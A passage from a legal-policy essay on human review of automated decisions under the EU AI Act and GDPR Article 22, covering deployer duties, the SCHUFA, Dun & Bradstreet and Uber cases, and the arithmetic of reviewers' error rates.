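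- **Interpret the output correctly.** A fraud score of 80 could mean an 80% chance of fraud, or only that the person scored higher than 80% of recipients. Suppose 2% of 100,000 recipients are committing fraud. Even if every one of those 2,000 people is among the 20,000 with the highest scores, 90% of that group is innocent.
- **Decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output.**
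- **Intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a "safe state".** For a machine, this usually means standing still. For benefits software it is less obvious, because switching off a model that has already suspended 300 payments leaves 300 people without money until the office restores them.

The Arkansas nurse could not change the hours the formula produced, so a high-risk AI system designed that way would breach the fourth requirement. CSG's proposal for Michigan is a harder case, because an examiner would have needed a manager's approval to override the system. The agency might reply that it had assigned oversight to the manager, but then nobody with the power to override the system would have reviewed the cases where the examiner agreed with it.

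Readers of the Act disagree about how much its clause on automation bias requires. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes the clause as "ensuring" that overseers remain aware of their tendency to rely too much on the system. The legal scholars Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) describe a duty on providers to enable that awareness, which is closer to the text. A provider might satisfy that duty with an on-screen warning and a chapter in the training manual, even if reviewers still accept nearly all of the system's flags.

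Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the Act concentrates on providers and so doesn't deal adequately with design and context as causes of automation bias. They also expect the awareness requirement to be hard to enforce. Both criticisms seem right. A reviewer who knows about automation bias may still follow the system's recommendation because she has 40 more files to finish that day, and a regulator would struggle to prove what she was aware of.

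Article 14 has one stricter rule, which covers remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. EU or national law may waive this requirement for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where it would be disproportionate. The two-person requirement does not apply to decisions about benefits, credit or insurance.

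### Whether a person must review every decision

The Act does not expressly require a person to review every decision by a high-risk system, and its wording suggests that such review is not generally required. Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee and override the system. The two-person rule, by contrast, forbids the deployer to act until two people have checked the individual result. Article 26 also forbids police who use AI to identify people in recordings to take a decision with adverse legal effects based solely on the output. These provisions would be largely unnecessary if every high-risk decision already needed human review. Article 26 also refers to systems that "make decisions or assist in making decisions", so lawmakers evidently expected some systems to make decisions themselves.

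*Human oversight of AI systems*, a legal commentary from In Principle, describes three models of oversight. With a human in the loop, a person must consciously decide on a result such as refusing someone a service. A human on the loop monitors an automated process, and a human in command keeps overall control of it. The commentary treats the last two as compatible with full automation. On this view, a benefits office might let its software stop payments immediately while a supervisor watches the daily totals, checks one case in twenty and can halt the process.

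The best argument for a stricter reading relies on the word "effectively" and on the rule that oversight must match the risk. Losing a subsistence benefit can do harm that a later payment won't repair. A supervisor who sees only totals, not individual cases, can't exercise the power to override the output "in any particular situation". A court could therefore decide that only individual review is effective for benefit terminations, while accepting less for systems whose mistakes are easier to undo. *How to Test for Compliance* lends this reading some support by treating effective oversight as what the Act requires.

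The first reading is more convincing as a general rule, though the second could well prevail for particular uses. The Court of Justice has not ruled on Article 14. Individual review does not always give more protection because, as *Constitutive vs. Corrective* pointed out, a person who must approve each decision but exercises no judgment is not overseeing the system.

Other law may require a human decision where the AI Act does not. Data protection law gives people a right to human intervention in some automated decisions, and Article 26 does not affect deployers' other duties under EU and national law. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU’s AI Act* argues that the Act's impact assessment is a minimum that member states may exceed for public bodies, but that they may not add to the duties on providers, which are fully harmonised. If that is right, a state that wants more scrutiny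 of benefits software would do better to regulate its own offices than the companies that sell to them.

### What the deployer must do

The central deployer duty listed on the European Commission's *Article 26* page is to assign oversight to people with the necessary "competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The Act defines none of these terms and sets no maximum caseload. It also covers the reviewer's qualifications in more detail than the review itself. Michigan's law requires an employee to examine the facts and decide independently whether there was fraud, but a deployer could appoint well-qualified overseers under Article 26 without committing any of them to examine a given case.

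The deployer must follow the provider's instructions for use but may organise its own staff and resources to carry out the oversight measures in them. If the instructions require a reviewer to compare each flag with the original payslip, an office that skips this is in breach. If the only advice is that "a trained user should consider the output", almost any procedure will comply. Providers have a commercial reason to prefer the vaguer wording, because a system that needs 25 minutes of skilled labour per flag is harder to sell.

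Article 26 also includes the following duties:

- The deployer must make sure that any input data it controls is relevant and sufficiently representative. This paragraph does not mention accuracy, so it is an uncertain basis for complaining about one wrong wage entry.
- It must monitor the system. If it has reason to think that following the instructions may endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it must tell the provider and the regulator and suspend use.
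- It must keep the system's automatic logs that are under its control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise.
- It must tell people that it is using a high-risk system to make, or help make, decisions about them.
- A public authority may not use a system that should be in the EU database but isn't.

Banks and other regulated financial institutions fulfil the monitoring duty by complying with the internal governance rules in financial services law, so a bank's reviewers may work under rules that were not written with AI in mind.

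Deployers do not always realise that these duties are theirs. An article published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, lists "That is the vendor's job" among the misconceptions its author meets when helping organisations prepare. The author thinks regulators will want evidence of how an organisation uses, monitors and logs each system, and how staff escalate problems.

Some deployers must also assess the effect on fundamental rights before they first use a system. According to the European Commission's *Article 27* page, this requirement applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and deployers of the credit and insurance systems on the high-risk list. The assessment must describe who is likely to be affected, the specific risks to them, how the deployer will implement human oversight, and what it will do if things go wrong, including how it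 will handle complaints. The deployer then notifies the market surveillance authority, the national regulator that enforces the Act, but doesn't need its approval.

Recital 96 of the AI Act suggests involving representatives of the affected groups and independent experts, but this is optional. Given such an opportunity, home-care recipients in Arkansas might have pointed out that the assessment missed a relative's night shifts.

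### A benefits office with 600 flags a day

Suppose a benefits office buys a machine-learning model that ranks recipients by their risk of fraud. The model produces 600 flags a day, and the office stops payments when a reviewer confirms a flag. With 12 reviewers each working seven hours a day, the average time available per case is 8.4 minutes, without allowing for breaks, meetings or phone calls.

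The seller and the office have different duties at each stage:

| Matter | The seller (provider) | The office (deployer) |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | Specifies oversight measures suited to the risk | Assigns competent, trained people with authority and support |
| Automation bias | Enables reviewers to stay aware of it | Trains reviewers and organises their work |
| Overriding a flag | Makes it possible in the software | Gives reviewers the authority to do it |
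| Logs | Designs the system to record events; keeps logs it controls | Keeps logs it controls |
| Effect on rights | Supplies information about the system | Assesses the effect before first use and notifies the regulator |
| Recipients | No duty to contact them | Tells them about the model and explains decisions on request |
| A faulty model | Corrects, withdraws, disables or recalls it | Reports serious risks and suspends use |

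Whether 8.4 minutes is enough depends on what the review involves. If a reviewer needs an average of 25 minutes to open the wage record, compare it with what the recipient declared and call her about any difference, the team can review about 200 flags a day, and the backlog grows by about 400 a day. The team would need 36 people to review every flag.

If the seller's instructions call for those steps, the office must either hire more reviewers or reduce the number of flags, for example by raising the model's threshold so that only the 200 highest scores reach the team. With a higher threshold, the office would miss some fraud, but it would no longer stop payments after reviews too short to justify stopping them. If the instructions don't include the steps, the main legal argument against the office is that reviewers who lack time don't have "the necessary support". That is a sensible reading,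 but Article 26 doesn't mention time, and the office can cite its freedom to organise its own resources.

The seller also deserves scrutiny. If it knew that the office had 12 reviewers and tuned the model to produce 600 flags a day, it probably did not provide for effective oversight in that setting. If the model shows reviewers only a score, they would have to work out the reasons for suspicion themselves, which could take most of the 8.4 minutes they have for each flag.

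The system's logs may not show whether anyone really reviewed a case. The employees' names in Michelle Davison's file did not show this either. A log might record that the model flagged recipient 4,182 at 09:14 and that a user clicked "confirm" at 09:22, even though the user spent seven of those eight minutes on another file. Better evidence would be a record of which documents the reviewer opened and for how long, whether she contacted the recipient, what she learned, and why she confirmed or rejected the flag. Much of this would come from the office's case-management software, and the duty to keep the AI system's logs does not necessarily cover those records.

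Six months may also be too short. If the office confirms a flag in January and deletes the log in July, a recipient who first hears of the debt in September can't use the log. The Act requires a retention period appropriate to the system's purpose, with six months as the usual minimum, so an office that collects debts over several years should keep its logs longer.

The share of flags that reviewers reject can mislead a regulator. If reviewers reject 12 of 600, the model may be very accurate, or the reviewers may be confirming flags without checking them properly. To find out which, experienced staff could re-examine a random 200 of the confirmed flags without seeing the first reviewer's conclusion. At 25 minutes each, this would take a team of 12 about one day. If 50 of the 200 were wrong, the original reviews would be missing many errors.

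Another test would add fictitious files containing known mistakes to the normal queue. The reviewers handle 12,000 flags over 20 working days, so 60 fictitious ones would hardly add to the workload. If reviewers rejected 45 of the 60, the estimated detection rate would be 75%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 63% to 84%. If they rejected only six, the review would almost certainly be failing. Reviewers who knew about the test might work more carefully than usual, so the result could overstate their normal detection rate.

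Under the Act, a provider must hand over documentation and any logs it controls when a competent authority makes a reasoned request, as shown in Osborne Clarke's marked-up full text, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The office must also cooperate with authorities. But the oversight articles do not specify a test of reviewers' performance, and *How to Test for Compliance* warns that traditional compliance testing can't easily handle a requirement for effective oversight. A tester can confirm in a few minutes that an override button works, but needs an experiment to find out whether tired reviewers press it when they should.

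### The right to an explanation

Suppose the office confirms a flag and stops a woman's housing benefit. According to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, she has the right to obtain from the office "clear and meaningful explanations" of the model's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies when a deployer bases a decision on the output of almost any system on the high-risk list, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. This includes decisions a human makes based on a system's recommendation, so the office must provide the explanation even if a reviewer made the final decision.

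The right has several limits. It applies to decisions, so if the flag leads only to an investigation, she may have to wait for the outcome before she can ask for an explanation. EU or national law can make exceptions, and the right applies only where EU law doesn't already provide it. The Act sets no deadline for the office's answer. The explanation also comes after the decision, whereas *Goldberg* required notice and a hearing before welfare payments stopped.

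Article 86 does not entitle a benefits claimant to a new human decision. Suppose the office tells her that the model flagged an unexplained deposit of €4,000 and that its reviewer treated this as undeclared income. She then knows to show that the money was a loan from her sister, but Article 86 does not require the office to read her evidence, reconsider the case or resume payments in the meantime. She would have to seek these through an appeal under national benefits law or, in some cases, a right under data protection law.

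*Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), by the European consumer organisation BEUC, says explanations must let people challenge decisions effectively. An explanation that the model "considered several financial indicators" would fail that standard. Ethel Jacobs's family similarly learned little from a letter announcing fewer hours of care. AlgoSoc, a research programme on algorithms and society, published a more sceptical view, that the right to explanation in Article 86 may have limited practical effect because data protection law already contains an equivalent. But Article 86 plainly covers decisions in which a person took part, which could matter where it is disputed whether the data protection right applies to such decisions.

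The woman can also complain to the market surveillance authority if she has grounds to think that someone has broken the Act, as the law firm Steptoe notes. The authority might then investigate the model or the office's procedures. But the complaint is not an appeal against the loss of her benefit, so the authority could find a serious breach without her payments resuming.

It is unclear whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 86* page, which predates the 2026 amendment, gives a starting date of 2 August 2026. The amendment, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postponed only the first three sections of Chapter III, which contain the classification rules and Articles 14, 26 and 27. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so read literally, it has applied since August. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that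 classify systems as high-risk don't apply until December 2027.

The second obstacle is that the transitional rule for systems already in use refers to "this Regulation" as a whole, which would include Article 86. An office could therefore argue that it owes no explanation under the Act until August 2030 for a model introduced in January 2027. The duty to tell recipients about the model is also postponed, so many wouldn't know to ask for an explanation.

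### Penalties

Agent Liability EU (2026), a compliance guide, gives €15 million as the maximum fine for breaching Article 26. Under Article 99, the maximum is 3% of worldwide annual turnover if that is higher, and the same ceiling applies to providers whose systems don't meet Article 14. Article 99 doesn't list Articles 27 and 86 among the duties that carry this ceiling. Member states must set the penalties for other breaches, so an office that ignores a request for an explanation under Article 86 could face very different penalties in different countries.

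Each member state also decides whether and how much to fine its own public authorities. The benefits office might therefore face no fine even for a clear breach, while the company that sold it the model could owe millions. Sparing the office a fine would protect taxpayers' money and perhaps the benefits budget, but it would give the office less reason to hire 24 more reviewers. The Act does not entitle the woman to compensation for the months she went without housing benefit.

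The 2026 amendment reduced the maximum fine for companies slightly too big to count as small or medium-sized. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), these have fewer than 750 employees and either annual turnover of up to €150 million or a balance sheet of up to €129 million. They now face the lower of the two ceilings, which for a software company with a turnover of €150 million is €4.5 million instead of €15 million.

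The amendment also divides supervision in some cases. If a company builds a benefits assistant on its own general-purpose AI model, the EU's AI Office alone supervises the company, while the national authority still supervises a benefits office that uses the product. If human review is poor, the two regulators might have to work out whether the interface or the caseload caused the problem.

### Amendments, guidance and standards in late 2026

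The amendment did not change the wording of Articles 14, 26 or 86. It changed Article 27 to let deployers reuse or refer to relevant parts of the impact assessment that data protection law may already require. This avoids duplicated work, but an office could copy over a general statement about "human review" without considering what a reviewer can do in 8.4 minutes.

The amendment also weakened a separate duty to train staff about AI. Providers and deployers must now support their staff's AI literacy, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) points out that Article 26 still specifically requires overseers to be competent and trained. An office therefore can't use the weaker general duty to justify leaving a fraud reviewer untrained.

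Official guidance on oversight has been slow to arrive. The Commission published its draft guidance on classification in May, and *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* (Bollard, King and colleagues, 2026) notes that guidance on compliance duties would follow separately. The amendment then required the compliance guidance to cover Article 26 as well as the design requirements, so it should eventually address deployers directly. In the meantime, AESIA, Spain's AI supervisor, has issued its own guideline on Article 14.

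The technical standard for human oversight, prEN 18229-3, was still in draft. *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), from the German standards institute DIN, gives the contents of the version DIN published for comment in August. The draft distinguishes reviewing results afterwards, intervening in response to alerts, and monitoring continuously, which fits the view that Article 14 doesn't require a person to approve every decision. It has separate sections on making reviewers aware of automation bias and on testing for it. If the final standard requires such tests, providers would have to do more than put a warning on the screen. Another section covers overload, which is the obvious problem in an office that receives 600 flags a day.

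The consultation closed on 7 October 2026, according to DIN. It may have been the last major step before publication. CEN and CENELEC (2025), the European standards bodies, had adopted exceptional measures a year earlier to speed up this work, and the law firm CMS reported that the faster procedure keeps public consultation as its final stage. CMS also reported that several members of the technical committee feared the procedure would undermine consensus. Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, lists the oversight standard as still in development.

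The standard will probably help sellers more than benefits offices. DIN says the standard is mainly for organisations that market AI systems or put them into service. But the draft also covers measures that a provider leaves to the deployer, so it could lead sellers to state more precisely what a reviewer must do. An office could then check whether its staff have time for those steps, ideally before it buys the model.

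## Credit scores and driver bans: when EU law treats a decision as automated

The AI Act requires an office that uses high-risk software to oversee it and, in some cases, to explain a decision, but it gives the affected person no right to have somebody reconsider the decision. In the EU that right comes mainly from Article 22 of the GDPR, which has applied since May 2018. Article 22 covers automated processing of personal data whether or not the software counts as AI. If an EU agency ran Michigan's logic trees, it might fall outside the AI Act's high-risk rules, but its fraud findings would clearly be open to challenge under Article 22.

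### What Article 22 forbids and what it allows

Under Article 22(1), a person has the right not to be subject to "a decision based solely on automated processing" that has legal effects on her or affects her in a similarly significant way. The leading interpretation is the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a judgment of the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) that lawyers usually call *SCHUFA* after the credit agency involved. The Court set out three conditions, all of which a case must meet:

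- There is a decision. The GDPR doesn't define the word, and the Court read it broadly enough to include calculating a credit score.
- Automated processing is the sole basis for the decision. This includes profiling.
- The decision has legal or similarly significant effects. The GDPR's preamble gives the example of a website that automatically refuses an application for credit.

The CJEU also held that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, so an organisation can breach it even if nobody objects. If Article 22 applied only when people invoked it, a lender that issued 10,000 automatic refusals and received 50 objections could be in breach in at most 50 cases. Many of the other applicants may not know that software refused them.

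An organisation may still let software decide alone if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if the person has explicitly consented, or if EU or national law authorises it and provides suitable safeguards. A benefits office would usually need such a law. The preamble mentions monitoring fraud and tax evasion as purposes the law could serve. Article 22(4) adds that an organisation may base an automated decision on sensitive data, such as health records, only with the person's explicit consent or for reasons of substantial public interest laid down in law. An EU version of Arkansas's home-care formula would have to satisfy that rule too.

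When the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person has at least the right to obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision. The text is vaguer about decisions that a statute authorises, but the CJEU held that the statute's safeguards must include the same three rights.

Human review can therefore happen before a decision or after it. Suppose an online lender's software proposes to refuse 1,000 applications a month. If staff properly review every proposal first, Article 22 doesn't apply. If the lender can rely on the contract exception, the software may issue all 1,000 refusals, and staff need to reconsider only those where the applicant asks. If 40 people ask, staff do 40 reviews instead of 1,000, but, as is usual with appeals, the 960 applicants who don't ask get no review. Article 22 also doesn't expressly suspend a decision while someone reconsiders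 it, which matters more to a person who has lost an income than to one who wanted a loan.

### SCHUFA: when the score is the decision

SCHUFA is a private German company that estimates how likely people are to repay loans and sells these estimates as scores to lenders and other businesses. A woman called OQ in the judgment failed to get a loan after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her and asked it to erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method in broad terms, but refused to disclose the factors or their weights, which it treated as trade secrets. It added that its customers made the decisions about contracts. The data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse declined to act, so OQ went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which referred the case to the CJEU.

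The CJEU held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The Wiesbaden court had found that a poor score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The CJEU saw a risk that companies could circumvent Article 22 if SCHUFA's argument succeeded. SCHUFA would have owed OQ no explanation because it had made no decision. The lender might have made an automated decision, but it generally doesn't know how the agency calculated the score, so it couldn't have explained the calculation to her.

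As a result, an agency whose scores have this effect must qualify for one of the exceptions and give people the information and safeguards required for automated decisions. The Wiesbaden court thought that only a German statute on scoring could bring SCHUFA within an exception, but doubted that it did, partly because the statute regulates the use of scores and not their calculation. The CJEU left that question to the Wiesbaden court.

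Verfassungsblog (2023), a site for commentary on constitutional law, emphasises that the ruling rests on a factual finding about what lenders did with the scores. The Court gave no percentage for how often lenders must follow a score. A bank might receive 1,000 applications with scores below its usual cut-off. If it refuses 980 of them without looking further, the score determined those refusals. If it reads the applicants' payslips and rent records and then lends to 400 of them, the score looks more like one input among several. But a bank that reviewed the files carefully might also refuse 980 if the scores were very accurate. Evidence of how a bank treats applicants whose documents contradict their scores would help show whether it reviewed the files or simply followed the scores.

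The ruling also leaves a practical problem with the right to human intervention. If the agency made the decision, the agency's staff must reconsider it. They can delete a debt that belongs to somebody else and recalculate the score, but they can't make the bank lend. The applicant would have to go back to the bank with the new score, or show that the bank had also made an automated decision.

It is less clear whether the same reasoning applies within a single organisation. A lawyer for a benefits claimant could argue that a fraud score is already a decision if caseworkers nearly always follow it. However, the Court was concerned about a split between three parties that left the applicant without information, and a benefits office that runs its own model has that information. A court might therefore ask instead whether the caseworkers really reviewed the cases.

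### Dun & Bradstreet Austria: what explanation a person can demand

A mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found that she could not afford it. When she asked how the agency had reached this result, it told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". The information it sent also indicated that her credit was very good. An Austrian court ruled in October 2019 that the agency had not explained enough. The city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the agency had already complied, although the agency had told CK nothing more.

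The court that heard CK's challenge appointed an expert, who thought CK needed the data behind each factor, the mathematical formula, the value she had received for each factor, and the ranges of data that would receive the same value. He also wanted the agency to list scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check that this information was accurate.

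In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU confirmed that Article 15 of the GDPR gives people a right to an explanation of an automated decision. The organisation must explain the procedure and principles it "actually applied" to the person's data, concisely and intelligibly enough that she can understand which of her data it used and how they led to the result. A complex formula is not enough, and neither is a description of every step of the calculation. The Court reasoned that a person who doesn't understand the reasons for a decision can't effectively contest it or express her point of view.

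The CJEU suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how far different data would have changed the result. For example, the agency might tell a customer that she would have passed if she had lived at her current address for three years instead of eight months. Most people would find this much more useful than a formula. If she has in fact lived there for six years, she can see at once what to dispute. But such an explanation might not reveal an error in a factor it didn't mention, so she may also need to use her separate right to see the data the agency holds about her.

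The agency objected that the explanation would reveal trade secrets. The concern is reasonable, since a competitor could copy a scoring method and an applicant could learn to manipulate it. The CJEU accepted that trade secrets deserve protection, but it did not let the agency decide for itself what to withhold. An organisation that claims secrecy must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. The Court also ruled out an Austrian provision that generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret, because the interests must be weighed case by case.

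This procedure would have helped the Medicaid recipients in Idaho who could not see their assessment booklet. But it is slow. More than five years passed between the first court's ruling for CK and the CJEU's explanation of what the agency owed her. Few people would have persisted that long over a contract worth €120 a year, and even a complete explanation would not entitle CK to the contract.

### Uber in Amsterdam: reviewers who confirmed fraud signals

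The CJEU did not need to examine a human reviewer's role in either case. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal did so on 4 April 2023, in claims by drivers against the ride-hailing company Uber. According to *Uber judgment*, a summary by the law firm BDK Advokati, Uber had closed four drivers' accounts for alleged fraud and told the drivers the decision was final. Uber replied that its software only detected possible fraud, using dozens of rules, and that two members of its operational risk team then made the decision. Uber's internal protocols required those employees to analyse facts besides the software's signal.

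On paper, this procedure is stronger than many of those in the American cases because it has two reviewers, requires them to look beyond the software, and lets them clear the driver. A lower court had accepted Uber's account in 2021. According to EU Law Analysis (2021), a legal blog, the court did so because the drivers had not contested the account, and Dutch civil procedure treats an uncontested statement as proven.

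The appeal court wanted to know what the employees had done. For three of the four drivers, it concluded that Uber had decided solely by automated means. The accounts of its rulings mention several facts:

- Uber did not explain how the employees had influenced the decisions. A protocol shows what they were supposed to do, which is weaker evidence.
- The court saw no evidence that Uber had contacted the three drivers or otherwise let them give their side, as BDK Advokati reports.
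- The reviewers made their decisions remotely, in Kraków, and Uber did not show what qualifications or knowledge they had, according to the AI Incident Database, whose account seems to follow the drivers' side.
- In a companion ruling, the court noted a lack of examples or figures on drivers whom Uber had contacted between a first warning and a final decision. WageIndicator's *April 2023* reports that Uber had not shown that the team's checks were "much more than a purely symbolic act".

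The fourth driver lost. Uber had interviewed him before closing his account, which he did not dispute, so the court found it plausible that a person had really intervened. Article 22 therefore did not apply to him, but the interview did not prove that Uber's conclusion was correct.

The different results in 2021 and 2023 show how much depends on who has to prove that a review took place. Drivers can't observe what happens in an office in Kraków, so they will usually lose if an uncontested description of the procedure is enough. A company that reviews cases properly, however, should have records it can produce. The appeal court also rejected Uber's claim that trade secrets justified withholding all information about the automated decisions. *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023), from Eurofound, an EU agency that studies working conditions, records a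 later penalty of €584,000 for Uber's slow compliance with the rulings.

### What makes human review meaningful

These rulings and the official guidelines suggest that meaningful review requires authority, information, time and actual reconsideration, although no court has set out the test in quite this form. EU data protection regulators adopted the guidelines in 2017 and revised them in 2018. *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023) explains that the guidelines require human involvement to be more than symbolic and the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision. The Arkansas nurse would not meet this standard because the nurse lacked that authority.

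A reviewer with authority also needs information that could give her a reason to disagree, because if she sees only the fraud signal, she can only confirm it or guess. BDK Advokati concludes that she must consider all relevant data, and the fourth driver's interview suggests that this may include the affected person's account. The Cigna doctors who reportedly signed denials in batches would have trouble meeting this requirement, however qualified they were. So would a caseworker who approves the school bus driver's denial without opening the driver's pay slip. Even if the caseworker's agency called its software decision support, a European court would be entitled to examine how the decision was actually made.

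Time is the least developed part of the test. Neither the guidelines nor the Amsterdam rulings appear to set a minimum review time, and a simple case may need very little. But a company will find it hard to prove that its staff weighed the evidence if they had no time to read it. If a team of two receives 300 fraud signals a day and each member works seven hours, dividing the cases between them allows 2.8 minutes per signal. If both must confirm every signal, each has 84 seconds per case. Requiring a second reviewer without hiring more staff can therefore make both reviews worse, especially if each reviewer expects the other to catch mistakes.

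Finally, the reviewer must actually reconsider the case. This is hard to prove directly, so a court will probably look for evidence such as written reasons, calls to the person affected and signals that the reviewer rejected. If reviewers never rejected a signal, that would count against the company but would not be conclusive.

When a review passes this test, Article 22 no longer applies, so the affected person can't use it to demand a second human decision, even if the first reviewer was careful but wrong. The Amsterdam court held that the GDPR's right to an explanation is also limited to solely automated decisions. Metikoš criticises this as a gap, because an algorithm can be crucial to a decision that a person formally makes. He prefers the broader view that Austria's data protection authority took in 2020, when it granted a request for an explanation although the decision was not fully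 automated. The CJEU's 2025 judgment concerned only decisions within Article 22, so it did not clearly resolve the disagreement. When Metikoš was writing, the draft AI Act contained no right to an explanation. The final Act does, and this should fill part of the gap once it takes effect.

It makes some sense to give fewer rights to people who have already had a proper review. But this gives companies a strong incentive to claim that a review was proper, so the test needs to be demanding and the company needs to provide the evidence.

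### The 2026 fine on Uber

In August 2026 the Dutch Data Protection Authority fined Uber €824,990,000 over automated decisions about drivers between 2018 and 2022. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers, and the Dutch authority handled it because Uber's European headquarters is in the Netherlands. Sterling reported in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* that it would be the second-largest fine yet under the GDPR.

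The Amsterdam court had examined whether reviewers did enough, but the Dutch authority found that no human reviewer was involved. *Automated decisions* (2026), by the French data protection authority CNIL, lists temporary deactivations for suspected fraud and temporary or permanent deactivations for low customer ratings. By this reasoning, a fraud flag that immediately stops a person from earning can be a decision even before anyone has found fraud. In Michigan, by contrast, the flag first led to a questionnaire.

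Uber disputes the decision. It told Reuters that the suspensions were usually brief, that it had never automated permanent deactivations, and that its policies include human review and let drivers challenge decisions. Monique Verdier, deputy chair of the Dutch authority, said that a human should have reviewed the decisions first, according to Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026). The disagreement is partly about timing, because later review satisfies Article 22 only if one of the exceptions allows the software to act first.

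Uber has a fair argument for acting quickly in some cases. If a thief takes over a driver's account at night, waiting for an employee could endanger passengers. The argument is much weaker for low ratings, because they build up over many trips and a person has plenty of time to review them. Even a brief suspension may be costly, since a driver who earns €120 a day would lose €360 over three days, whatever the review later finds.

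The Dutch data protection authority fined Uber EUR 824,990,000 for unlawful automated decision-making. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, reported in October that Uber had stopped the violations and appealed the fine. The fine does not compensate drivers, who would have to claim their losses separately.

A Dutch collective action may test how far Article 22 applies to everyday management. In *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*, Stichting WIE International alleges that Uber's software unlawfully decides which rides to offer drivers and how much they earn. A single €12 ride may not affect a driver significantly, but a system that consistently offers him lower-paying rides could reduce his income as much as a suspension does.

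### The proposal to change Article 22

On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus, separately from the amendment that postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties. One change concerned the exception for automated decisions that are "necessary" for a contract. On a strict reading, an automated decision is not necessary if an employee could have made it instead, and an employee nearly always could. The proposal would have made clear that an organisation can use the exception even when a human could make the decision.

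Businesses that support the change argue that it would prevent an overly broad reading of Article 22. For example, if a lender receives 20,000 applications a month for €300 loans and an employee spends 15 minutes on each, the reviews take 5,000 hours a month, or more than 30 full-time staff. At €32 an hour, each review costs €8, which the lender would have to recover from a loan that might earn it €30 in interest. Many customers would probably prefer a cheaper loan and an answer within a minute, as long as they could ask for a person to review a refusal.

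EDRi (2026), a network of European digital rights organisations, objects that the proposal would move Article 22 away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. In *SCHUFA* the Court relied on that understanding when it held that people need not invoke the right themselves. The new wording might not matter much if the three exceptions stayed equally narrow, but the change to "necessary" would widen the one that private companies are most likely to use. A company could try to use that exception not only for small loans but also to refuse a mortgage or close the account that provides most of a driver's income, and the person would get human review only if they asked for it afterwards.

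The proposal soon ran into difficulty in the Council, where the member states' governments negotiate. The Council's presidency circulated a compromise text on 20 February 2026. In March, EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed a Council draft that appeared to have dropped the changes to the structure of Article 22. A draft does not bind the Council, and the European Parliament must also agree to any amendment, so the change then looked less likely but was still possible.

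## Experiments on whether reviewers catch a system's errors

A reviewer may have the authority, information and time that Article 22 seems to require and still confirm a mistaken fraud flag. The protection she provides depends on how many of the system's mistakes she notices and how often she reverses correct results.

### How many wrong flags survive review

Let e be the share of fraud flags that are wrong, c the share of wrong flags that reviewers reverse, and w the share of right flags that they clear by mistake. The share of upheld flags that is wrong is then:

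e(1 − c) / [e(1 − c) + (1 − e)(1 − w)]

The share of upheld flags that are wrong is the number of wrong flags reviewers uphold divided by the total number they uphold. Suppose a system flags 1,000 people for fraud, 300 of them wrongly, and reviewers mistakenly clear 5% of the 700 flagged correctly. If reviewers catch 60% of the wrong flags, they uphold 120 wrong flags and 665 correct ones, so about 15% of the people they find to have committed fraud are innocent. If they catch only 10%, they uphold 270 wrong flags and the share rises to about 29%, barely below the 30% the office would get without review.

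The table counts both kinds of mistake per 1,000 flags, again assuming that reviewers clear 5% of the right ones.

| Wrong flags | Share caught | Wrong flags upheld | Right flags cleared | Mistakes before review | Mistakes after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 60% | 120 | 35 | 300 | 155 |
| 300 | 10% | 270 | 35 | 300 | 305 |
| 20 | 60% | 8 | 49 | 20 | 57 |

The reviewers in the last row are as good as those in the first, but the system is so accurate that they have few errors to correct and many chances to introduce new ones. Review nearly triples the number of mistakes. It spares 12 innocent people a fraud finding but lets off 49 who committed fraud. An office could reasonably accept that trade, particularly if the penalty is four times the overpayment, so a fall in overall accuracy doesn't by itself show that review is a bad idea.

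Agencies rarely know what share of a system's flags are wrong or what share of those errors reviewers catch. For example, Michigan's 44% reversal rate for investigated cases would be consistent with investigators catching 25% of wrong flags if half of all flags were wrong, or 81% if four-fifths were. Experiments can measure reviewers' performance more directly because the researchers usually know which outputs are wrong.

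### Wrong suggestions to caseworkers and doctors

The experiment closest to benefits work concerned SNAP, the US food assistance program. For *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) recruited 125 caseworkers from nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles. These caseworkers help people apply for benefits but don't decide their applications. Each answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about California's rules. A control group of 31 worked alone, while the other 94 saw a chatbot's suggested answer beside each question. The researchers varied the number of wrong suggestions from none to 21.

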